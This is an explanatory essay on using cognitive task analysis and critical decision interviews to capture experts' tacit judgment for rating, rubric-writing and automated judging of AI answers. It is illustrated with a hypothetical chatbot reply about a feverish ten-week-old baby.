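# Capturing experts' tacit judgment for AI oversight with cognitive task analysis

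## Expert judgment, tacit knowledge and human feedback in AI training

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods, mostly interviews, for finding out what skilled people notice as they work, how they interpret it and how they decide what to do. Psychologists developed these methods mainly for training and for designing decision aids. AI developers now have a similar problem because they train and check language models using judgments of answer quality. In a field like medicine, the judgments worth having come from experts, who can often judge an answer faster than they can explain their verdict.

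In a hypothetical case, a parent tells a chatbot that a ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.2 °C and is "unusually quiet". The chatbot kindly explains that most fevers come from ordinary viruses and that frequent feeds will keep the baby hydrated, and it advises the parent to watch the baby for a day and call a doctor if the fever persists. The advice about fluids is accurate. Lay raters like the answer, which is clear and warm and matches what many of them did with their own children. An experienced nurse sees at once that it is dangerous. In a baby under three months, a temperature of 38 °C or more calls for urgent medical assessment, because a baby that young can have a serious bacterial infection with hardly any other sign of it, and a baby who has gone quiet may be too ill to cry. The friendly tone adds to the danger because it makes the parent more likely to wait.

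The age limit is textbook knowledge, and the nurse would state it if asked. The nurse's reading of "unusually quiet" is harder to specify, because plenty of healthy babies are quiet. The phrase worries the nurse in combination with the baby's age and temperature, and because the parent thought it worth typing. A nurse writing general rules for judging fever advice might never think to mention this.

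### What experts leave unsaid and what they cannot say

Tacit knowledge is what a person uses in skilled judgment but does not, or cannot, readily put into words. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in *The Tacit Dimension* started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the fuller argument. A cyclist keeps upright without knowing how, and may even hold a completely wrong theory of it. People recognise a face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. In one of the paper's main examples, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

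Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to a whole (the face, the disease) while relying on particulars that they do not attend to in themselves. Turning attention to the particulars disturbs the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. It can also reveal some of them, but others are harder to identify, as two experiments in the paper show. In one, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when questioned, though they could have seen the right ones if someone had pointed them out. In the other, people learnt to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Polanyi calls knowledge of that kind "unspecifiable in a stronger sense".

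Much of what experts leave out of an interview goes unsaid only because it seemed too obvious or nobody asked, and a better question may bring it out. Other knowledge cannot be put into words, and the most an interviewer can do is collect cases where the expert uses it. Polanyi points out that even a definition can end in pointing at examples, which leaves the learner to work out what words cannot convey. People can also be sincerely wrong about their own skills, so a fluent explanation is not proof that the interviewer has found the real one.

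### How fireground commanders decide

CTA's best-known account of expert decisions comes from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, about real and mostly non-routine incidents. The researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices between options but almost never did. At 127 of the 156 points where a commander could have acted differently, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a kind and responded in the usual way. The researchers found signs of a commander weighing two or more options at under 12 per cent of the points. Most of the decisions took less than a minute, and the commanders often did not feel that they had made a decision.

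Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In rough outline, the commander matches the cues, the goals and whatever seems to be driving events to a type, which is a sort of merged memory of many similar fires. From the type, the commander gets expectations about what will happen next and a list of possible actions, with the most usual first. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first action. The commander orders it if it works in imagination, and otherwise alters it or drops it and tries the next.

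One rescue in the study shows the whole sequence. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a road sign at a highway overpass. The commander first thought of the standard harness, pictured turning the woman over to fasten it, and saw that this would endanger both her and the crew. A second standard device had the same problem. The commander looked briefly for another way to use it, gave up, and then thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which buckles from behind. All this took less than a minute, and the commander never compared two options side by side. Recognition quickly supplied a workable option, but didn't guarantee that it was the best one. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and was caught by a crew on a ladder below. The commander later realised that a plain rope would have worked better.

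Two other incidents are more relevant to what an interview can recover. In the first, a commander was directing water at what looked like the heart of a house fire, with little effect, and noticed that the place was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The commander ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. The commander attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues explained it as a response to a mismatch among heat, sound and the effect of water, which normally go together. Their explanation is plausible and useful for training, but they inferred it from the incident, and the commander did not report it.

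The second incident was a fire in a plastics factory, where a commander cleared a roof because it felt spongy. All roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters, and the researchers concluded that nobody can describe the feeling that matters. The interview therefore captured the name of the cue and its meaning (fire directly below), but not the commander's ability to tell a dangerous roof from a safe one. Klein and colleagues remark that "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice but of little use, because the expertise lies in knowing when it applies.

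The counts have limitations. They rely on what commanders remembered, sometimes years later. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives themselves to establish that a moment had been a decision, and the team did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions alike. The study also deliberately looked for time pressure. In its one slow emergency, an oil pumping station fire that burned for about a week and was outside the local crews' experience, people deliberated far more, usually in groups. A nurse reading a chatbot's answer is under no such pressure and could, in principle, take time to compare options. But the nurse would probably still rely on recognition, as the commanders did. A very young baby with a fever and a change in behaviour is a recognisable type of case that calls for a particular action, and the chatbot's answer recommends a different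 one.

### Expert systems and the origins of cognitive task analysis

AI researchers had already encountered the problem of tacit knowledge when they built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and reasoned from it. Getting the rules from the specialist was slow and expensive, and the results were incomplete, so builders came to call this step the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

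In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) argued that a catalogue of facts, rules and procedures misses what is distinctive about expertise, much as knowing phonetic rules, syntax and vocabulary does not make someone fluent in a language. They also thought the format could distort what experts report. A fault tree (a branching diagram of what can cause a failure) may suit the programmer, but a diagnostician who does not think in fault trees may misdescribe the work when forced to use one. Asking about ordinary practice was not enough either, because routine knowledge has become automatic and the expert has little to report, while a wholly novel puzzle leaves the expert reasoning like a beginner. Klein and MacGregor therefore asked about real incidents between these extremes, which were unusual and handled well only because the person was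 an expert. This is the basis of the critical decision method, an interview that goes over one such incident several times.

CTA developed alongside expert systems as a broader response to the same problem. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide it into three phases: eliciting knowledge, analysing it, and representing it in a form others can use. Observation and documents can supplement the interviews. The older critical incident interview produces a description of what someone did, whereas CTA uses the incident to ask what the person noticed and why it mattered. AI developers might heed Brown and colleagues' view that the methods suit complex, uncertain work in which the thinking is hard to articulate. They expect another method to do better when the question is mainly about the features of a task.

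### Ratings, rules and rubrics

A supervision signal is any information about the quality of an output that developers use to train or check an AI system. The simplest signal people supply is a rating, which is a score for one answer or a choice between two, with no explanation required. Lambert's textbook on training with such choices, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers use people's preferences as a stand-in because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's output. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes two ways to collect these preferences. Some raters see two answers side by side and pick one. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

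A model in training produces far more answers than people can rate, so a reward model scores them instead. This second model, often a language model with an added scoring part, learns from the human choices to give higher scores to answers that people would probably prefer. Training then pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. If lay raters preferred the kind reply about the baby, the reward model will tend to favour replies like it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) adds, citing earlier benchmark work, that reward models are brittle predictors of how good the finished model will be.

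Hiring nurses as raters would correct the verdict but not record the reason for it, since a low mark could be for the advice to wait, the tone or the length. Better software for raters does not by itself change this. One interface that Shi describes breaks two answers into separate claims and links the matching ones. This might well help a rater spot the sentence about waiting a day, but the training data would still be a single choice between two answers. One advantage of ratings is that a nurse can mark down a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. With enough ratings, a model can pick up the pattern and learn something the nurse could not have put into words.

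Stated rules are the criteria experts write down when asked directly how they judge. AI developers have used written principles in a similar role, most famously in Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticises and compares answers against a fixed list. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe such lists as global, meaning that they apply to every conversation and take little account of the particular one. The nurse might write that advice should be accurate, should not frighten parents needlessly and should send them to a doctor when the symptoms are serious. A grader who does not know that these symptoms are serious could pass the chatbot's answer on all three rules.

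A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output, and many are written for a single question. For the baby, a rubric might give ten points for telling the parent to get urgent medical assessment, subtract eight for any suggestion of waiting and add two for explaining why. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes writing rubrics as "knowledge externalization", which means making implicit standards explicit. The largest expert effort it reports is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue. A physician assessing a specific dialogue is better placed to write criteria than one writing rules in the abstract, because the case can bring a criterion to mind. Even so, a rubric includes only what its writer thought of and could put into words. The paper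 calls the cost of expert rubrics prohibitive, and this cost has led researchers to have language models draft the criteria from the task description, a reference answer or the differences between preferred and rejected answers. If a model drafts a rubric from the preferences of people who missed the danger, the rubric could easily omit it too.

People or an automated judge must then apply the standards. An automated judge is a language model, sometimes with added program code, that scores outputs against standards its developers supply. It can mark an answer as a whole, choose between two answers, or go through a rubric one criterion at a time. A reward model learns its standard from thousands of examples, whereas the judge gets much of its standard as text, so a sentence from an interview could go straight into its instructions. Shan and Shao note that wording and format can change the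 scores. The criterion "Responds appropriately to warning signs" leaves the judge to work out what the warning signs are. "Tells the parent of a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more to seek urgent assessment" specifies both the sign and the response, but it doesn't cover a baby whose temperature is 37.9 °C and whose parent uses the same two words.

The nurse could spend an afternoon rating answers, writing rules or drafting a rubric, or could spend it being interviewed about one real baby who had seemed well enough to everyone else. What could that interview add to the ratings, the rules and the rubric?

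## Choosing the judgments and the experts

An interview is worth the nurse's time only if the nurse assesses sick babies better than other people do. The interviewer cannot tell this from the interview alone, because a confident nurse with a good story may still be wrong. Evidence of skill has to come from the kind of work the nurse does or from a record of how the nurse's past judgments turned out.

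### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that skilled intuition is recognition of the kind the fire commanders relied on. It requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback so that the person can learn those cues. Klein, who led the firefighter study, had spent years documenting the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman had spent a career documenting its failures, so they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

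An environment can be regular and still uncertain. Poker is regular because the better bet wins more money over time, even though good players lose many hands. Long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity, and the experts Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein would trust a nurse's intuition about a baby over a trader's intuition about a share. A developing infection probably gives early signs, whereas any public sign of a share's future would already have moved the price.

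Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true. A nurse on a telephone advice line faces a milder version of the problem. If the nurse decides a baby is well and the parents go to another hospital that night, the nurse may never hear about it and will count the call as a success.

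Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already attributed researchers' conflicting conclusions about experts to differences between the tasks those experts performed. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists. In Shanteau's account, experts do well when what they judge does not change, the task repeats, the problem can be divided into parts, and feedback and objective analysis are available. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors were among those who performed well, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts were among those who performed badly.

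Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in a profession. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. Developers therefore need to choose the judgments before they choose the people. The nurse may be very good at telling which feverish babies need urgent care, but no better than anyone else at predicting whether a worried parent will follow advice.

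Asking the nurse which judgments to trust would not help much, since people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one by how it feels. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about them after learning this.

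### Clinical and statistical prediction

The strongest evidence against expert judgment comes from studies that compare it with simple formulas. In these studies, a clinician predicts an outcome from what is known about a person, while a formula combines some of the same facts in a fixed way. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these studies in 1954, with outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though the clinicians had more information.

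Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled a much larger set of studies on health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. Kahneman and Klein give the counts as 63 studies favouring the formulas, 65 showing no difference and eight favouring the clinicians. More experienced clinicians did not outperform the formulas either, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included patient interviews.

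Kahneman and Klein do not conclude that the clinicians were incompetent. In most of the tasks the outcome was hard to predict, and the formulas often failed too. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same facts. Kahneman and Klein add that none of these studies showed clinicians missing a strong, valid cue that the formula had used.

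A formula also needs a measurable outcome, many similar cases and a complete list of variables, which chatbot answers seldom provide. Developers rarely learn, for example, what happened to the baby after the parent closed the chat. Someone also has to think of the variables. A statistical model could have weighed a parent's phrase "unusually quiet" only if someone had first noticed that parents' descriptions were worth recording. An interview might supply such cues, even if a formula would later combine them better than the nurse does.

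Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) offer a broader reply in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Their company, Forum AI, builds automated judges from expert interviews. They argue that Meehl's successors exposed the weakness of *unstructured* judgment, and that expertise is most reliable when experts turn it into explicit procedures. They cite Tetlock's later work on "superforecasters", who used structured methods, regularly checked their accuracy, and predicted events unusually well.

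Structure probably makes experts more consistent, which was much of what the clinicians lacked. It cannot guarantee that the content is right, because a standard based on interviews gets its weights from what the experts believe, while a statistical model gets them from recorded outcomes. Goldfarb and colleagues also suggest that intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment contain tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. That may be true of particular tasks, but intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers were all on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Anyone building a judge in these fields would therefore need to show which tasks qualify.

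### Experts as judges of AI answers

The nurse learnt about fever by seeing babies and then finding out, over hours or days, which of them became seriously ill. Marking chatbot answers provides no such feedback. After the nurse gives the answer about the ten-week-old a low score, the next answer appears, and nobody reports whether the parent waited. The nurse also can't see the baby's colour and breathing or hear its cry.

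Experts can perform much worse when the setting changes. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, gave experts a task with the same logic as one they were good at but without its familiar context, and their performance plummeted. They concluded that the experts had learnt rules of thumb tied to the setting without grasping the underlying concept. A nurse reading about a feverish baby keeps more of the familiar context than those experts did, so the drop may well be smaller, but years of bedside experience are still not direct evidence that a nurse can mark text well.

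AI errors may also look unfamiliar. A colleague who explains fluids and fever clearly will usually know the age limit too, so a fluent explanation is some evidence of a person's competence, but much weaker evidence of the chatbot's. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes from three AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. The errors included invented identities and dates. Excluding these, because access to a patient record would have filled in the details, still left 24.8 per cent of notes with an error that survived the checks. A doctor who has just seen the patient would seldom invent an identity, so doctors have had little practice looking for that mistake in a colleague's notes.

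Direct tests of experts on AI text have had discouraging results. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. But the physicians were working through messages, and someone asked only to find faults might catch more.

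Other tests gave better results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures on omissions, which are hard to spot because there is no text to object to. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4 per cent of omissions. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words, which is easier because the surrounding text shows that something is missing. They found 62 per cent on average, but individual scores ranged from 42 to 92 per cent, so a project's results could depend heavily on which radiologist it hired.

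The expert and the model may also fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that whether a clinician and a model are safer together than apart depends on this overlap, since a second reader adds nothing on a case that both get wrong. Shared failures limit a training signal in the same way. If the nurse overlooks the same danger as the chatbot, neither the nurse's rating nor the interview will include it.

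Developers could supply some of the missing feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool called AI Consult that warned clinicians of likely mistakes during real visits. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits in which at least one first check raised a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent over the study. Among those who did not see them, it stayed at 45 to 50 per cent. Because this measure relies on the tool's own alerts, the clinicians may partly have learnt how to avoid triggering them. But the result suggests that a nurse could practise on AI answers with known errors, and learn after each answer what the error was, before anyone relied on the nurse's marks.

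### Identifying the experts

To identify skilled people, Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommends grading practitioners on a scale borrowed from the craft guilds, from novice through apprentice, journeyman and expert to master. Journeymen work competently without supervision, while experts are unusually accurate and can also handle rare or difficult cases. Interviewers can place someone on the scale using the person's career history, colleagues' opinions and measured performance, and Hoffman advises using more than one of these.

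In a career interview, the interviewer estimates how many hours a person has spent on the task itself. Common benchmarks for expertise are ten years of full-time work or 10,000 hours, a figure from studies of chess, but the right number depends on the field. The most senior weather forecasters in one of Hoffman's projects had 40,000 to 50,000 hours. Because people tend to overestimate their hours, Hoffman suggests halving the total. The interviewer also asks about the range of cases the person has handled, since "mere years of experience does not guarantee expertise". In the fever example, hours spent assessing young infants would matter most, and 20 years on an adult ward would count for little.

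In peer nomination, colleagues rate one another's knowledge and accuracy, or name the people they go to for advice. Colleagues see work that a CV doesn't record. In one organisation Hoffman describes, long-serving staff generally received more requests for advice, but the person colleagues consulted most was not the longest-serving. Peer nomination can be awkward in a small team, so Hoffman recommends that the interviewer not know whom a participant is rating.

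But reputation may reflect little more than seniority. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Expert Status and Performance* with 123 experts in six workshops on subjects such as public health, animal disease and ecology. The experts rated themselves and each other on how well they would answer factual questions in their field, and then answered them. Their ratings of themselves correlated closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.85), even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings from their peers.

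These ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. The correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 on the first attempt and from −0.47 to 0.12 after discussion, where a negative figure means that higher-status experts came closer to the truth. None was statistically significant. Most were negative, as expected, and with 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions per workshop, Burgman and colleagues could easily have missed a modest link. Estimating a quantity is also a different task from recognising a sick baby, so the result may not apply to that kind of judgment. Seniority may still help to exclude beginners, but it is a weak basis for choosing among experienced people.

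Measured performance is better evidence when outcomes are known. A hospital could compare a nurse's past triage decisions with what happened to the babies, or give several nurses the same old cases and see who identifies those that ended badly. Such tests can reveal large differences between experts. The magazine Resources reports that when some experts say they are 90 per cent certain that a value lies within a range, they are right less than 10 per cent of the time, while other experts' confidence is justified. Giving more weight to experts with better records improves the combined estimate.

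Often nobody knows the right answer. *How generalizable is good judgment* describes a minimum test for this situation: an expert should judge similar cases alike and different cases differently. A nurse who sends every baby to hospital is consistent but fails the test by treating different cases alike. Someone who consistently applies a mistaken theory could pass, so the test can rule people out but cannot show that anyone is right.

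Goldfarb and colleagues screen candidates with a mix of pre-scored and ambiguous cases, and assess how thoroughly they reason rather than whether they agree with the researchers' answers. This makes sense for a project that needs people to explain themselves, but it could favour articulate candidates over accurate ones, which is a drawback when the purpose is to capture what experts find hard to say.

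### Disagreement and the reliability ceiling

Well-qualified experts often disagree about AI answers. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored management advice from AI systems, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.158. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts choosing the better of two AI-written research reports agreed 58 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 50. Agreement can also vary within one task. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement was 0.80 on how soothing the replies were but 0.40 on endorsement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

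Disagreement limits how well any reward model or automated judge can appear to do when developers test it against expert ratings. The relevant quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that is stable and not noise. A standard formula connects it to the correlation that a test will show:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the expert ratings)

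Suppose that the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.49, and that an automated judge is perfectly reliable and perfectly valid. The observed correlation between the two is then 1 × √(1 × 0.49), or 0.70. If 49 per cent of the variation in the ratings reflects the quality of the answers and the rest is noise, even a perfect judge can account for only that 49 per cent, and the correlation is the square root of the share accounted for. A developer who saw a correlation of 0.65 would therefore be only 0.05 below the maximum, and trying to raise it beyond 0.70 would mean trying to predict noise.

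The formula also shows how an automated judge can agree with experts more than they agree among themselves simply by being less noisy. Two experts whose ratings each have a reliability of 0.49 will correlate with each other at only 0.49, while the perfect judge will correlate with either of them at 0.70. The judge in *The Alien Space of Science* matched individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while the experts matched each other 58 per cent of the time. *What Users Cannot See* warns against reading such a gap as proof that the AI judges better than people do.

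Averaging several experts' judgments raises the ceiling because some of the noise cancels out. Three raters with an individual reliability of 0.49 have a combined reliability of about 0.74, which raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.86. If we treat the 0.158 among the management experts as the reliability of one rater, the average of all 16 would have a reliability of about 0.75. These calculations assume that the differences between experts are noise. If half the nurses share a cautious approach and the other half a relaxed one, averaging their judgments produces a standard that none of them uses.

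High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because nurses who share a blind spot can agree closely and all be wrong. The ceiling applies only to a judge's agreement with the ratings. Testing the judge and the raters against what happened to the babies could show that the judge is better than the raters, or that both are wrong.

### Error and reasonable disagreement

The largest study of why physicians disagree about AI answers is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). It analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion from HealthBench, a collection of medical dialogues with scoring criteria written by physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases overall and in 25.8 per cent of those about emergency referrals, the category closest to the feverish baby.

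Most of the variation in the physicians' grades, 81.8 per cent, depended on the particular case or on chance, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of it. The criterion explained 15.8 per cent. The identity of the physician explained just 2.4 per cent, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement, so harsh and lenient grading was not the main problem. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. This pattern is partly a result of how quality was measured, because Borgohain and Mariathas judged the quality of an answer from the same votes.

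Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where a dialogue lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain and 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but they have more trouble when each of them has to guess what the patient left out. Even so, these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

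Much of the rest could be physicians disagreeing with themselves. No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not check. They cite a study of pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, repeated their own verdict only 53 per cent of the time. Having experts grade some items again would measure this with little extra work. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a method for evaluating clinical answers, does this and reports how often experts agree with themselves.

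Suppose one nurse passes the chatbot's answer about the ten-week-old and another fails it. If the first nurse misread the age as ten months, pointing out the error should end the disagreement. Now suppose the baby is five months old, has a temperature of 38.5 °C and is feeding and smiling. One nurse wants the baby seen that day, while the other would accept home care with a clear list of warning signs. Both know the facts, and each would give the same verdict again next week. They disagree about how many healthy babies it is worth sending to a clinic to catch one sick one, and no further fact about this baby will settle that.

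Developers can separate the two kinds of disagreement by supplying the missing facts, letting the experts hear each other's reasons, and then asking each expert for a second verdict in private. Burgman and colleagues used a very similar procedure, and the experts' average accuracy improved in all six workshops. They had no comparison group that answered twice without these steps, so some of the gain may have come from answering again. Private second answers at least make it harder for a senior person to sway the others by rank alone.

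Some disagreement will remain. Goldfarb and colleagues call it "reasonable pluralism" and refer such cases to a larger group of experts, with a majority vote if the group cannot agree. A vote produces a usable label, but the label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or five to four. Borgohain and Mariathas would keep the full distribution of votes, so that a developer can tell whether a model was wrong or gave an answer that a minority of physicians shared.

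Several standards are worth keeping when informed experts apply each one consistently and the standards differ because of a trade-off, such as between missed illness and needless visits. A health service could then choose the cautious or the relaxed standard for five-month-olds, depending on what its clinics can handle. The case of the ten-week-old needs only one standard, because the nurse who passed that answer had misread the age.

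## Conducting a critical decision interview

In a critical decision interview, the interviewer takes an expert through an incident several times, focusing more closely each time on the moments when the expert's judgment mattered. In *Supporting Domain Characterization in Visualization Design Studies With the Critical Decision Method*, Cibulski, Dimara and colleagues divide the interview into five stages: choosing the incident, hearing the whole story, building a timeline, picking out the decision points and probing them. Their experts were engineers who use simulation data to design things like water turbines. That is desk work with charts and screens, so it is closer to reviewing a chatbot's answers than firefighting is.

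The interviewer prepares by reading. Hoffman says it would have made no sense to use up a terrain analyst's time by asking what limestone is. Likewise, the interviewer should know the age limit for fever in babies before meeting the nurse. Reading also makes it easier to notice when an expert does something the manuals leave out. One weather forecaster told Hoffman's team about a very useful rule that was unlikely to get into an official procedure. She predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

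### Choosing the incident

The incident should be non-routine and have called for the expert's skill. Klein and MacGregor prefer cases from the previous three months, although they found that people still seemed to remember critical incidents well a year or more later, having thought and talked about them since. Cibulski and colleagues add that the expert should have been the main decision-maker, and they warn against cases that a formal procedure settles. For example, a six-week-old with a temperature of 39 °C would be a poor choice because any nurse who knows the age limit would send the baby to hospital, and the interviewer would learn only the age limit.

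Asking about mistakes can draw out several kinds of expert knowledge. Klein and MacGregor sort this knowledge into five rough kinds: rules and routines, perceptual discriminations, causal patterns, similar past cases, and a sense of what is typical. According to their chart, questions about errors can elicit four of the five, more than any other type of question. But a nurse may not want to discuss a missed infection with a stranger, so the interviewer may have to leave errors until later in the conversation.

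Experts who choose the incident themselves may pick the one they are proudest of. Hoffman's "recent case walkthrough", a shortened form of the interview, avoids this by asking about their most recent problem, though that problem may be routine. Hoffman uses the walkthrough mainly to learn about a field and build rapport with the expert before a longer interview.

### From the first account to the decision points

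The expert first tells the story from beginning to end while the interviewer listens. Klein and MacGregor asked fire officers to describe everything from the moment the alarm came in, and interrupted only for clarification. They found that the officers were more cooperative because this established the interviewer as a listener, not an interrogator. It also lets the expert choose what to emphasize. If the interviewer asks a nurse about a baby's temperature in the first minute, the nurse will probably keep talking about temperature.

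The interviewer then turns the story into a timeline that shows the order of events, roughly how long each took, and what information the expert had at each point. The order matters more than the clock time. Cibulski and colleagues put thoughts on the timeline as well as actions, so "I thought he looked settled" would be an event. The interviewer reads the timeline back, and the expert corrects it and fills in gaps. Klein and MacGregor say this second pass helps the expert recall details of the setting, and they compare it with a technique that helps eyewitnesses by taking them through events from more than one point in time. Klein and MacGregor also almost always let people draw a map. The interviewer can check some details against written records.

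Klein and MacGregor's interviewers also marked any fact the expert didn't know when it occurred, and noted when the expert learnt it. This is especially important for a medical case. If a blood test came back the next morning, the result cannot have been a reason for what the nurse did the night before, even if it fits the story.

Next, the interviewer marks the decision points, the moments when someone could have understood the situation differently or done something else. Some are obvious because the expert says "I had to decide whether". Others are judgments mentioned in passing. In one of Cibulski and colleagues' examples, an analyst remarks that a shape in the data looks like an anomaly but can safely be ignored. A moment counts even if the expert never considered an alternative, as long as a less experienced person might have chosen one. The fire commanders rarely compared options,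 so an interviewer who marked only the moments when they did would miss most of what they did.

### Probing the decision points

The interviewer now asks about each decision point, using questions called probes. The table lists the main probes from Klein and MacGregor and from Hoffman, adapted to the nurse's work.

| Probe | Question to the nurse | What the interviewer hopes to learn |
|---|---|---|
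| Cues | What were you seeing, hearing or feeling at that moment? | Which features changed the judgment, including any without a technical name |
| Information | What else did you know, how did you know it, and how sure of it were you? | Which facts the nurse relied on and which the nurse doubted |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve at this point? | Whether the nurse's understanding of the case had changed |
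| Expectations | What did you think would happen next? | What type of case the nurse took it to be |
| Options | What else could you have done, and why didn't you? | The grounds for rejecting an alternative |
| Past cases | Did this remind you of an earlier patient? What was different? | The examples behind the nurse's sense of what is typical |
| Guidance | Did you look at any written guidance? Did you have to adapt it? | Where good practice departs from the official procedure |
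| Missing information | What did you want to know but couldn't find out? | Cues the nurse would have used if they had been available |
| Hypotheticals | What would have changed your decision? What if you had done nothing? | Which cues were essential, and what the nurse feared |
| Novice errors | What would a newly qualified nurse have done here? | What experience had taught the nurse to notice |

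The question about goals often reveals the turning point. In one of Cibulski and colleagues' cases, an engineer began by looking for strengths and weaknesses in an existing turbine. The pressure pattern on the blades then suggested cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles that can damage metal, and the engineer's goal changed from understanding the turbine to reshaping its blades. Klein and MacGregor call this a shift, as distinct from an elaboration, in which new information makes the existing goals more specific. A shift is a good place to ask about cues, because something must have caused it.

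Asking directly for cues works least well for fast, recognition-based decisions, where the interviewer most needs them. Klein and MacGregor found these cues hard to obtain because the experts were less conscious of them, and they say virtually every other method has the same difficulty. The other probes partly make up for this by approaching the cue indirectly. An expert who cannot say what looked wrong may still be able to say what a beginner would have missed, or what would have made the scene look normal. The most successful list of cues the researchers had produced came from paramedics, who described how they recognised heart attack victims, in some cases before the standard symptoms appeared. The list became the basis for a training video.

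The question about novices is particularly useful for checking AI because a chatbot's dangerous answer is often one that a competent beginner might give. When experts describe beginners' mistakes, they are also describing plausible wrong answers. Klein and MacGregor's guide for fire officers has the interviewer ask a more specific question, which is at what point in their career the officer would not yet have known enough to make the decision well. Experts can answer this more easily than a general question about novices because they can think back to themselves at that stage.

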